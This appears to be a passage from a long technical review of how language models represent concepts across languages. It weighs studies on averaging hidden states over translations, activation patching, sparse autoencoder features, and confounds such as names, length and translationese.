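A model would not normally produce the average of five hidden states from any text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural hidden states with those created by three common interventions, including one that adds differences between means. All three produced vectors outside the model's usual range.

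An averaged vector that differs from those the model normally produces is often harmless, since later layers may ignore the unusual part. But it can also activate pathways that ordinary text doesn't, and these may happen to produce the expected answer. The experiment would then appear to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Dumas and colleagues' averages are unlikely to have succeeded purely by accident, because the model had to produce a particular word out of thousands, in a language specified elsewhere in the prompt. The definitions make an accident even less likely. However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model handled the average as it would a word it had read. Comparing the later hidden states and attention patterns in the two cases would test this more directly.

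### Simple, picturable nouns

The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified vocabulary. Words like "book" and "lemon" have close equivalents in most languages, so they are probably the easiest case for a shared representation. Mathewson's results for the translation encoder suggest that averaging would work less well for pronouns and words with several senses.

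The 200 pairs in the first experiment used only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Pairs that share a concept aren't independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as 200 separate observations is probably too narrow.

Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that they didn't test concepts tied to one language. Their example is the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. Translations into languages without a word for this would need a phrase or a near-equivalent, so an average over them might lose what makes the German word distinctive.

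## Do averaged concepts translate better because their meaning is purer?

In a 2026 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Körner and colleagues repeated Dumas and colleagues' patching test under stricter conditions. The model again translated averaged concepts about as well as words it was given directly, and often better. But when the researchers examined the answers by hand, they found that some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, or translating a word it would otherwise have copied. Neither change requires the average to contain a purer version of the meaning.

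### A stricter design

The main model was EuroLLM-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained mostly on European languages. The researchers tested 26 copies saved during training. English made up half of the training data for the first 90 percent of training and about a third after that. Spanish and French made up around 6 percent each, and Estonian and Finnish only about 1 percent.

Körner and colleagues took nouns from *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a dataset of 1,888 English word pairs with human translations. They formed 256 new pairs from these nouns, each with a concept to insert and a concept to replace. The new pairs cover 398 different concepts, several times as many as in the original experiment, and some are abstract or rare, such as "afterworld".

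They scored the whole word because different words, such as "organ" and "organizer", may start with the same token. They also accepted only the dataset's own translation. BabelNet's synonyms, which Dumas and colleagues had used, were too broad for this vocabulary, and for "acid" they included many street names for LSD. However, good answers can now count as wrong. The dataset translates "wife" into French as "femme", so a model that translates "femme" back as "woman" gets no credit.

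The average excluded English and both languages of the target prompt. This fixes the main flaw of the earlier test, in which the average already included the Chinese word that the model had to output. For French to English, the average covered 42 source prompts, one for every ordered pair of Spanish, Mandarin, Cantonese, Polish, Russian, Estonian and Finnish. But these prompts contain only seven different words for the concept, each of which appears in six prompts. For the purpose of cancelling residuals, this is therefore an average over seven languages, several of which are closely related.

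The exclusion is also less complete when the model writes Chinese, because leaving out Mandarin still leaves Cantonese, and the two share many written nouns. EuroLLM translates Cantonese fairly well without having trained on it, which the researchers attribute to this similarity. The results for English and Russian are therefore cleaner.

### Four settings

The researchers compared four ways of getting the model to translate a concept. For the concept CURTAIN and a French-to-English prompt, they are:

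| Setting | What the model works from |
|---|---|
| Average | The mean hidden state for "curtain" over 42 prompts in other languages |
| English copying | The hidden state from one prompt that asks the model to repeat the English word "curtain" |
| Same pair | The hidden state for "rideau" from a different French-to-English prompt |
| No patching | The French word "rideau", which the model reads normally |

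In the first three settings, the prompt contains an unrelated French word, and the researchers overwrite the hidden states of its last token from layer 10 onwards.

The same-pair setting shows how patching itself affects accuracy. The inserted vector comes from the right word in the right kind of prompt, yet accuracy was the same as without patching or lower, particularly for languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues suspect that some information about the original word remains. This is plausible because the patch doesn't change the word's earlier tokens and layers. An averaged vector that only matches the unpatched accuracy may therefore have offset some loss from patching.

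### Better than reading the word?

Throughout training, patching in the average worked at least as well as not patching for most language pairs. The gains were largest when the model wrote English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. The researchers think this reflects how well each output language is aligned with the shared concepts. Russian grammar may also contribute, since nouns in the wrong form count as errors and were more common in Russian.

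The unpatched prompt is a weak baseline when the model handles the input language poorly. EuroLLM was not trained on Swahili and largely fails to translate from it. Patching a Swahili-to-English prompt replaces the Swahili word with an average over languages that the model handles much better. Any gain comes from the model no longer having to process Swahili, and the same applies to a lesser extent to Estonian and Finnish. As one would expect, the input language affected accuracy much less with patching than without it.

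English is a stricter baseline. When the model had to write Russian or Chinese, averaging over several languages gave no higher accuracy than a single unpatched word in English, the model's best language.

### Is the averaging needed?

The English-copying setting tests this more directly, because it inserts a vector from a single language. When the model wrote English, copying was the best patching setting early in training, and the average was nearly as good. When it wrote Russian or Chinese, copying was consistently on par with the average or worse. This surprised the researchers, who had expected both languages to be well aligned with English.

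One language is enough to move a concept between prompts, as in the original experiment, so averaging may help but isn't necessary. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also patches without averaging. It takes a word's hidden state from a prompt for copying Japanese and inserts it into a prompt for translating Japanese into English. An ordinary bilingual model wrote the inserted concept in 39.8 percent of cases, and a model pretrained with the paper's proposed method did so in 58.8 percent. These figures aren't comparable with EuroLLM's, but they show that training can make a large difference even without averaging.

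The average may do better for Russian and Chinese because English words are ambiguous too. A model can copy "bank" in English without knowing whether it means a riverbank or a business, but it needs to know which to write the word in Russian. The translations in the average would supply that information. However, the model did at least as well when it read the same English words normally, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The copying prompt may be part of the cause, because the model only has to repeat a word and its hidden state may contain less of the information that translation needs.

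As in the original experiment, the researchers didn't patch each source language separately, so it remains unclear whether the average works better than the best of its seven languages alone.

A vector can work across languages and still depend on which languages the model learned, even when it comes from an English word. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages. They placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The placements differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models with different random seeds. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where patching experiments usually look for shared concepts. Different second languages could push the same concept in opposite directions.

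### What the wrong answers look like

Native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian labelled the answers the model gave with the average inserted. They covered all 256 concepts in English and Chinese, but only 111 in Russian. All three annotators labelled a sample of 120 English answers, and their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Label | Expected word | Model's answer |
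|---|---|---|
| Exact match | poverty | poverty |
| Synonym | outlander | foreigner |
| Differs in one aspect of grammar | actor | actress |
| More general | liquor | drink |
| More specific | insect | honeybee |
| Same category | skirt | dress |
| Related idea | archer | arrow |
| Left untranslated | culture | cultura |
| Wrong | aunt | sheep |

The first two labels count as correct and the next six as partly correct. Partly correct answers outnumbered wrong ones in every language setting, so the average usually brings the model close to the intended concept even when the model misses the exact word. Exact-match scoring counts "dress" for "skirt" as just as wrong as "sheep" for "aunt".

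More answers were too general than too specific. Körner and colleagues expected this because they thought a poorly aligned concept was more likely to come out as a general term. Averaging could also contribute. If the Polish and Finnish words for a drink cover slightly different things, the average of their representations may keep only the broader idea. But the annotators applied these labels only to answers produced with the average inserted, so it isn't clear whether the model makes fewer such errors when it reads a single word.

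### How an average picks a sense

French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The unpatched model translated it as "avocado", but with the average inserted it gave the expected "attorney". The translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". For French "tour", the unpatched model copied the word, which also exists in English, while the patched model wrote "tower". Körner and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent gains are changes in behaviour like these rather than better translation ability.

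They attribute the changes of sense to the averaging. If only one language merges two senses in a word, the other languages outweigh it, and the average reflects the dominant shared sense. Linguists call such a merger colexification, which *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) defines as one word form expressing two different concepts in a language.

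Suppose the vector of an ambiguous word lies halfway between its two senses, and we average the vectors of the words for TOMORROW in seven languages. If only Spanish uses a word that also means "morning", one of the seven vectors is half "morning", so "morning" makes up 0.5/7 of the average, or 7 percent. If four of the languages used such a word, the share of "morning" would be 2/7, or 29 percent.

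Outvoting can't explain the published examples by itself, though, because the average never includes the target prompt's input language. In the Spanish-to-English test, the researchers replaced the ambiguous "mañana" with an average of words from other languages, so the model didn't have to interpret it. One unambiguous word, such as Finnish "huominen", might have had the same effect. Spanish is outvoted only in tests with other input languages, such as Polish to English, where "mañana" is one of the seven averaged words.

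The comparison also favors the average. The translators of *Multi-SimLex* worked from pairs of English words and were instructed to preserve the relation between the two, so they often knew which sense was intended. The unpatched model is given only "avocat", after a few unrelated examples, with nothing to indicate the intended sense. This difference explains part of the average's better performance on ambiguous words.

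The same reasoning applies to "tour". Averaging over seven words in several scripts prevents the model from simply copying the French word, because the average contains no single word to copy. This helps the model translate correctly, but the unpatched model may also have represented the concept well and copied the word anyway.

### Isolating a meaning or replacing it?

Removing an accidental ambiguity can reasonably count as isolating a meaning. The two senses of "avocat", lawyer and avocado, belong to unrelated words that happen to look the same, so removing the avocado sense from a vector for LAWYER removes no part of that concept.

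Other mergers are less accidental, such as French "femme", which covers the closely related ideas of woman and wife. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* builds concept vectors from such mergers, because concepts that share a word tend to have similar meanings. Averaging over languages that separate the two senses makes the vector more precise, but the vector no longer represents everything "femme" could mean to a French reader. If the French text is about a woman whose marital status is unknown, a vector for WIFE is more specific than the text and possibly wrong.

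Translation can also add distinctions. Mandarin has no single word for "brother", only separate words for an older and a younger one. The *Multi-SimLex* translators chose the word that better suited the English pair, or one at random if neither did. An average that includes Mandarin therefore contains some information about relative age that the English word does not. Cantonese makes the same distinction, so two of the seven languages in the French-to-English average may add this information.

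Whether the average is purer depends on what the researcher wants to represent. It is a good candidate for representing a concept that someone has already defined by choosing its translations. But it discards the range of senses a word has in its own language, so it is a poor way to represent what that word means there.

Translations are imperfect even at separating senses. *Fine-Grained Word Sense Disambiguation Based on Parallel Corpora* reports that grouping the uses of English words by their translations was about 74 percent accurate with six Romance, Slavic and Finno-Ugric languages. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer languages or more closely related ones, because related languages are more likely to merge the same senses. *One Sense per Translation* (2021) found that the assumptions needed for translations to serve as a list of a word's senses all hold at once for only a small fraction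 of senses. Averaging will therefore leave many ambiguities, especially when the languages are related.

A fairer test of purity would use only words that have one sense and don't look like a word in the output language. If the average still beat a vector from the best single language on those words, neither sense selection nor copying could explain the advantage.

### When shared concepts appear in training

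The average already worked at EuroLLM's earliest checkpoints, the first of which comes after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1 percent of training. English copying was not far ahead at that point, so Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concepts don't strongly precede shared ones. But because the average worked almost from the start, these checkpoints can't show how the shared concepts formed.

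Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) studied earlier stages of training in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it every 185 million tokens. At first, the model mostly copied. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, copied words made up as much as 56 percent of its answers. At about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that shared no tokens with their translations.

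To see when the middle layers had developed enough for translation, the researchers combined those of earlier checkpoints with the first and last layers of the finished model. The combination reached 90 percent of the finished model's accuracy with middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training. The middle layers therefore seem to have developed before the model could make full use of them. This is only indirect evidence for shared concepts, because the experiment didn't examine or average hidden states. The finished model also translated only 32.1 percent of the words correctly.

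EuroLLM's training data includes parallel texts, which could have taught it to represent translations alike. Körner, Matveev and colleagues did not deliberately include parallel texts in the second model's training data, although a small amount got in by chance, and the model still learned to translate between words with no tokens in common.

Parallel texts may still make the concepts more precise. In the last 10 percent of EuroLLM's training, its developers added texts aligned across many languages instead of mainly with English. Exact matches then increased more than synonyms. Körner and colleagues credit the new parallel data, but the share of high-quality text rose from 9 to 34 percent at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

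### Rare words and other models

With the average patched in, the model was wrong more often on rare words than on common ones, and it almost never got some rare words right. Frequency mattered far less without patching. For French and Spanish input, patching produced more errors on the rarest concepts than not patching. These results suggest that averaging doesn't mainly remove noise, since it should then help most with rare words, whose vectors are probably the noisiest.

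Körner and colleagues suggest that rare concepts are poorly aligned across languages, while the model already translates French and Spanish well. A plain mean would make this worse because it weights every language equally. The model may hardly have seen the Estonian counterpart of a rare English word, but the Estonian vector counts as much as the Spanish one.

The researchers also tested two larger models, but only with English as the output language. Apertus 8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, could already use the average at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and improved little afterwards. OLMo-2 7B, trained on an English corpus that probably contains some other languages by accident, could also use the average and got better at it during training. But copying a single English vector generally worked better, especially early on. When a model is much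 better at one language than the others, a single vector from that language can be the better choice.

All of these patching results concern nouns. *Multi-SimLex* also contains verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Körner and colleagues left out because different parts of speech may behave differently. Mathewson's low similarity scores for pronouns suggest that they may, so the results for nouns may not carry over to other parts of speech.

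## Does averaging work on sparse features?

The experiments so far averaged raw hidden states. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) instead converts a text and its translation into short lists of active features, then combines the two lists. The combined lists were better than the English lists for identifying equivalent concepts. But before averaging, the method discards every feature that the two languages don't share, and in the paper's worked example, this step accounts for nearly all of the effect.

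### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. Its encoder turns the hidden state h into activations:

a = σ(Wh + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and σ sets all but the larger values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one fixed direction d for each active feature:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + c

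There are far more features than entries in h, but few are active at once. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used about 262,000 features for Gemma 3 4B, whose hidden states have 2,560 entries. Only 100 to 150 features were active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for one thing, such as a topic or a language. To find out what that is, they look at the texts that activate the feature most, and usually have a language model write a label.

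Shared meaning might be easier to find in such a list than in a raw vector. If Chinese text has its own feature, a researcher can delete it instead of hoping that it averages away. A plain average only dilutes a feature that some languages lack, but a researcher with lists can keep only the features that all the languages share. This is closer to the definition of content in the theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues.

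However, the features never capture the whole hidden state, so an analysis of features misses anything in the reconstruction error. Qian and Scherrer scored the reconstruction as 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the hidden state's length. The score was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Matching classes between ontologies

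An ontology is a formal description of a domain that lists classes, such as Author and Paper, and the relations between them. O'Reilly and colleagues used 16 ontologies about conferences, with 867 classes in total. The ontologies come from a public benchmark that also lists 174 known matches between classes in different ontologies.

They turned each class into a short summary text and a longer verbose one. The verbose text for one Author class begins "Author is a SubClassOf some writes Contribution". A machine translation library produced rough French and Chinese versions. In the Chinese version of this text, it translated one occurrence of "subclass" as a word for a social class.

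The researchers ran every text through Gemma 2 2B and used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, to list the text's active features at each layer. They combined each English list with the list for one translation, then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. They correlated these similarities with the known answers, coded as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Since only 174 of about 95,000 comparisons were matches, they randomly sampled an equal number of non-matches.

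| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Verbose | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

These are average correlations, and higher is better. A correlation of 0.39 means that similarity accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in whether two classes match, compared with under 1 percent for English summaries alone. That is a large improvement, but similarity would still be a poor way to match classes.

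With 348 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.20 could easily be noise. So could the difference between French and Chinese for summaries. The researchers suggest that Chinese works better because it has fewer function words, but only the results for verbose texts support this.

Shared names may also explain some of the matches. The paper's example of a true match, with a similarity of 0.84, is between two classes both called Author. A program that compared only names would also find this match, and the paper doesn't report how well such a program would do.

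### What happens to "Author"

For the verbose Author text, the English list has 11 different features and the Chinese list has eight. Three appear in both:

| Feature | English | Chinese | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2446 | 57.1 | 21.1 | 39.1 |
| 5327 | 79.7 | 44.5 | 62.1 |
| 6035 | 71.6 | 39.7 | 55.7 |
| Eight others | 36.1 to 61.4 | inactive | dropped |
| Five others | inactive | 15.4 to 73.1 | dropped |

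This method keeps only the features that the English and Chinese versions share, then averages their values. An ordinary average would have kept all 16 features, with the 13 unshared ones at half strength. By the published numbers, dropping the eight English-only features turns the English vector by about 48 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.67. Averaging the remaining three values with the Chinese ones turns it by only another 3 degrees, a similarity of 0.999. The averaging hardly matters here, since the researchers compare classes by cosine similarity, which ignores length.

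It could matter more for other classes. The simplest test would be to keep only the shared features and leave their English values unchanged. If the correlation for summaries stayed near 0.39, the averaging would be unnecessary.

Even then, the gain might have little to do with meaning. All the English texts use similar artificial wording, such as "SubClassOf", which could make unrelated classes look alike. If the translations don't activate the features for this wording, the intersection removes those features. One of the features it dropped from the Author list, 3391, has a label about parameters in brackets, which sounds more like formatting than meaning.

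O'Reilly and colleagues don't report two controls that would help here. One would drop the same number of features at random, to show whether shorter lists alone raise the correlation. The other would keep only the features that a class shares with the translation of an unrelated class, like the mismatched control for raw hidden states. The researchers also add only one translation at a time, so their results don't show whether a third language would help.

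### Do the surviving features represent authors?

According to the automatic labels of the three surviving features, feature 2446 responds to the token "Sant" in connection with "orum" and "ana", 5327 to numerical outputs and technical symbols, and 6035 to the token "N" near digits. None of the labels mentions authors, people or writing. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't fit intuitively, but still conclude that the remaining features are "a purer representation of the core semantics", which the labels don't support.

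They don't refute it either, because automatic labels can be wrong. The paper's link for feature 6035 also leads to an autoencoder for attention in the model's first layer, where we would expect features for individual tokens. Features from a middle layer might look more meaningful.

A larger study suggests that when a feature stays active across translation, this is only moderate evidence that it represents meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B. The number of features active in both texts, divided by the number active in either, averaged 0.39 for matching sentences and 0.13 for unrelated ones, so the overlap depends on content. The same measure gives 3/16, or 0.19, for the Author text, but the models and methods differ too much for a close comparison.

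Karne then examined the labels of features that were active in both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A third of the labels did not describe content, and most of those described surface form, even though the two sentences differed in language, script and wording.

An intersection can also discard features that represent meaning. Karne found that 21 to 30 percent of activations of content-labeled features disappeared in Serbian, depending on the layer. Suppose a feature fails to activate 20 percent of the time in each of six languages, independently. It would survive an intersection of all six only 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶), whereas an average would keep it at 80 percent strength. Each added language makes the intersection stricter, so it may eventually remove more meaning than language-specific information.

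### Sorting features over many texts

One pair of texts is weak evidence that a feature is specific to one language, because a bad translation can easily fail to activate the feature. Other researchers have classified features using hundreds or thousands of parallel sentences.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each feature by its mean activation in one language minus its mean activation in nine others. Removing the two highest-scoring features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had much less effect on the other languages. The features also depended on context. A Spanish feature became more active on a French or Korean noun when the noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence.

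Adding such a feature can change the language a model writes in. In *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to translate English sentences without naming the target language. When they added a single German feature, the model wrote in German 97 percent of the time. But the translations scored only 18 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 38 when the prompt asked for German.

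Few features seem to be specific to one language, at least by strict criteria. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 such features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, counting only those active in nearly all texts of a language. Most were in the middle to late layers. Features common to at least nine of the 15 languages studied were mainly in the early to middle layers.

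*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2025) used a related tool that breaks down each layer's computation instead of its hidden states. It scored each feature from 0 (active in only one of five languages) to 1 (equally active in all five). The scores were highest in the middle layers of the paper's 12-layer models, even in one trained without any English, so a model can share features across languages without converting everything into English.

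In 2025, Anthropic studied the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used the same core features for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question. This result is stronger evidence than feature overlap alone, because it shows that the model uses the shared features. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

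In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap between translations grows with the length of the text. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences shared more features than the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite pattern, so the increase isn't just an accumulation of stray activations. Short class descriptions may therefore give the model too little context for many shared features to appear.

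### When is an overlap meaningful?

Some features will appear in several lists by chance. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) shows how to check for this. It ranks features by how strongly they distinguish slang from literal usage in English, Hebrew and Russian, then counts how many are in the top 100 for all three languages. There were nine in one layer and ten in another. When the slang and literal labels were randomly shuffled within each language, the average count was 0.74 and the maximum was 7. There is no such baseline for O'Reilly and colleagues' three surviving features.

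Even an overlap that isn't due to chance may have little effect on what the model does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that start the process of translation in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and found 22 that recurred in four combinations of source, target and prompt language. Only one met both of these conditions: doubling its activation consistently improved translations, and removing it generally made them worse. Gemma 3 4B gave the same result, again with one feature out of 22.

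The amount of sharing also varies greatly between models. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) trained autoencoders on five models solving the same maths problems in six languages. Two languages shared 87 to 96 percent of active features in Gemma 3 4B, but only 4 to 6 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. Keeping only the shared features would therefore remove almost none of Gemma's active features and almost all of Llama's.

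Bogdanov and Huang also tried training the autoencoders to give similar features to the same problem in every language. This made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer tested. But it did not make the shared features more interchangeable in Gemma, where swapping their values between languages disrupted the output more per feature than before in all 16 layers.

Qian and Scherrer ran the kind of random control that O'Reilly and colleagues' experiments lack. They took hidden states from prompts that Gemma 3 4B translated well into English and copied them into prompts that it translated badly. Before copying, they removed the features specific to each text, keeping those active in at least 90 percent of the texts. This improved the translations at layer 16 but made them worse from layer 17, where the copied state begins to supply content. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen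 features did much more damage, so the effect depends on which features are removed, not just how many.

The same study suggests that deleting language features may not remove the language from a representation. Copying whole hidden states switched 76 to 97 percent of the outputs to English. When the researchers instead changed a few features per layer that they had manually linked to the languages, only 0 to 5 percent of the outputs were in English. They edited only the last token of the prompt, so this doesn't contradict the German steering result. But at that position, no small set of features that an intersection could remove seems to carry the signal for English.

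## What do translations share besides meaning?

Averaging across translations of a sentence keeps whatever they have in common, not only their meaning. The translations usually contain the same names and numbers. If they all come from one English original, they may share some of its phrasing, and the model's representations of them may all be shifted towards English. In the additive model, these shared features act like correlated residuals, which averaging can't remove. An average could therefore do well in removal and insertion tests partly because of features that have little to do with meaning.

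### Names, length and spelling

A name like "Einstein" is much the same in most languages, so a model could match two translations by the name alone. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, tested this in speech models. They trained a linear map from each speech model's vectors to the sentence vectors of a text encoder, then used it to find the English translations of sentences spoken in languages that weren't in the map's training data.

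The control replaced every name in the English texts with a placeholder such as "the place". The weaker multilingual models then found the right text only 7 to 14 percent of the time, close to the 6 percent of a model trained only on English speech. The two strongest models still found it 31 and 33 percent of the time. When the texts contained only names, accuracy was well below that with the full texts. Names therefore seem to matter a lot in the weak models, but they can't explain the results of the strong ones.

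The same control would work for translation averages. It matters more for Acevedo and colleagues' 2025 comparison, which used sentences from novels full of characters' names. Their 2026 sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules", give a model fewer names to match.

Length survives translation too, since long sentences usually have long translations. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, showed how this can distort similarity scores. Suppose every hidden state is a shared offset plus random noise, and we average m of them for one sentence and n for another. The expected cosine similarity is roughly

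cos ≈ 1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)]

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the offset. Averaging more tokens cancels more noise, so the offset makes up more of the result. In their simulation, ρ was about 41. By the formula, two unrelated 10-token sentences would have a similarity of 0.20, and two unrelated 100-token sentences 0.71. In Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths explained 23 percent of the variation in similarity between English and French translations, and 33 percent for English and German.

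Centring should remove most of this effect, because it removes the offset. The effect also can't explain the 2026 sentence experiments, since Acevedo and colleagues pooled exactly three tokens from every sentence. Even without these precautions, length is little help in identifying a sentence. When Krahn and Fosler-Lussier matched recordings to texts purely by their rank in length, they were right 0.63 percent of the time, compared with about 0.29 percent expected by chance for 350 test sentences.

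Shared spelling can lead a model to represent words similarly even when their meanings differ. The German word "Gift" means poison, but a model may use the same token for it as for the English word. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compares models that differ in which tokens two languages share. Shared tokens with different meanings in the two languages could still develop aligned vectors, especially if the languages were distantly related. But words with similar meanings also had more similar vectors in models whose languages shared no tokens, so a model doesn't need common spelling to align meanings.

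The evidence on script is mixed. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that Llama and Gemma models use largely different neurons depending on whether a language is written in its usual script or in Roman letters, even when they understand both versions. Changing the script affected the neurons more than shuffling the words did. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) found that how closely two languages are related matters more than script for how similarly models represent them. Both findings could be true if relatedness shapes the overall arrangement of representations while script affects many individual neurons.

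In the *RomanLens* experiment, averages from native scripts and from Roman letters worked almost equally well, so script may have little effect for single words. But four of the six languages in the 2026 sentence experiments use the Latin alphabet. Comparing an average of those four with an average of four languages in four different scripts would show whether sharing a script contributes to the result.

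Topic and register (how formal or casual a sentence is) are harder to rule out because a researcher can't replace them with a placeholder. The mismatched control can't separate topic from meaning because an unrelated sentence usually differs in both. A stricter control would use a sentence with a similar topic and vocabulary but a different meaning, such as "We must carefully rewrite the rules". If removing that sentence's average did almost as much damage as removing the correct average, most of the effect would come from topic and vocabulary.

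*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) used a language model to write such near misses, sentences that look like a given French or German sentence but mean something else. Two encoders from the multilingual E5 family still picked out the true translation 87 and 91 percent of the time on average. Both encoders were trained for this kind of matching, so the hidden states of an ordinary language model may separate near misses less well.

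### Phrasing inherited from English

Translated text tends to differ from text written directly in the language, a difference linguists call translationese. Part of it is interference, where the translation keeps patterns of the source language. The Spanish version of the rules sentence, "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas", has a counterpart for nearly every English word. A Spanish speaker who wasn't translating might have written "Hay que respetar las normas".

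If six translations all follow the English closely, they share its choice of what to mention and, as far as each grammar allows, its structure, as well as its meaning. Acevedo and colleagues asked for plain and faithful translations in five of their six languages, which may have made those translations follow the English more closely.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how common translationese is in the output of language models. They trained classifiers on European Parliament speeches to distinguish those by native speakers from human translations of English speeches. The classifiers labelled 92 to 100 percent of Gemini's and Llama's translations into German, Spanish and Greek as translated. On a more carefully filtered set of German and Spanish speeches, the figures were 61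 to 90 percent.

These classifiers rely on subtle statistical patterns across passages of about 2,000 tokens. For example, speeches originally in German use "auch" ("also") more often than translated ones. Such patterns are barely detectable in a six-word sentence, so high detection rates don't mean that every short translation carries strong traces of English.

Sentence structure carried over from the source language is more relevant to short sentences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Literalism*, 2025) had expert translators mark unnatural passages in translations by GPT-4 and other models of its time. The translators marked over a fifth of the text in 45 percent of English–Chinese documents and 51 percent of German–English ones. Awkward sentence structure was about twice as common as awkward phrases in the Chinese translations and five times as common in the English ones. One model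 kept the German word order and put "at high temperatures" near the start of an English sentence, although it would have sounded more natural at the end.

Newer models translate less literally. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) scored translations from English into 54 languages on an index from 0 (free) to 1 (literal). Human translations averaged 0.582, and Gemma 4 31B came close at 0.594. Qwen3 32B scored 0.614 without step-by-step reasoning, and the older NLLB models scored up to 0.619. Better translations can therefore reduce translationese.

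The researchers in the same study also compared literal and natural translations of English idioms using LaBSE, an encoder that gives translations similar vectors. For example, the literal French translation of "I have other fish to fry" is about frying fish, while the real French idiom is about having other cats to whip. For texts made of three such sentences, the literal translations, which lose the idioms' meaning, had an average similarity of 0.87 to the English, compared with 0.76 for the natural ones. If language models' hidden states behave in the same way, close agreement between translations may partly reflect word-for-word correspondence.

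There is also evidence that models represent sentence structure partly separately from language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studied how Llama 3 translates into languages with different word orders. In an experiment with French and Dutch, patching began to change the word order at layer 14 but the output language only at layer 17. Averaging over languages would preserve structure that doesn't depend on the language.

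How much grammatical information averaging preserves probably depends on the languages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the units that a Gemma model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72 percent of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none.

Still, English structure doesn't seem to dominate the sentence averages, since removing the averages didn't change the grammar classifier's accuracy. The classifier tested only for sequences of parts of speech, though, so this doesn't rule out subtler borrowing, such as the choice of "observe" over "respect".

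The clearest test would be to change the source language. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small models on English text that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages. Models predicted each other's training text better when their source languages were similar, so translations keep recognisable traces of their source. An average built from sentences first written in Turkish should carry traces of Turkish phrasing instead of English. If removing that average from the English translation's vector still made English paraphrases much harder to find, English phrasing couldn't be the main reason for the difficulty.

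An easier test would keep the English originals and vary how literal the translations are. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish its own translations, the share of clearly unnatural documents fell from 43 to 25 percent. *Translationese-index* (2025) proposes a graded measure of translationese, which would let researchers check whether more literal translations produce a larger ablation effect.

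### A pull towards the main language

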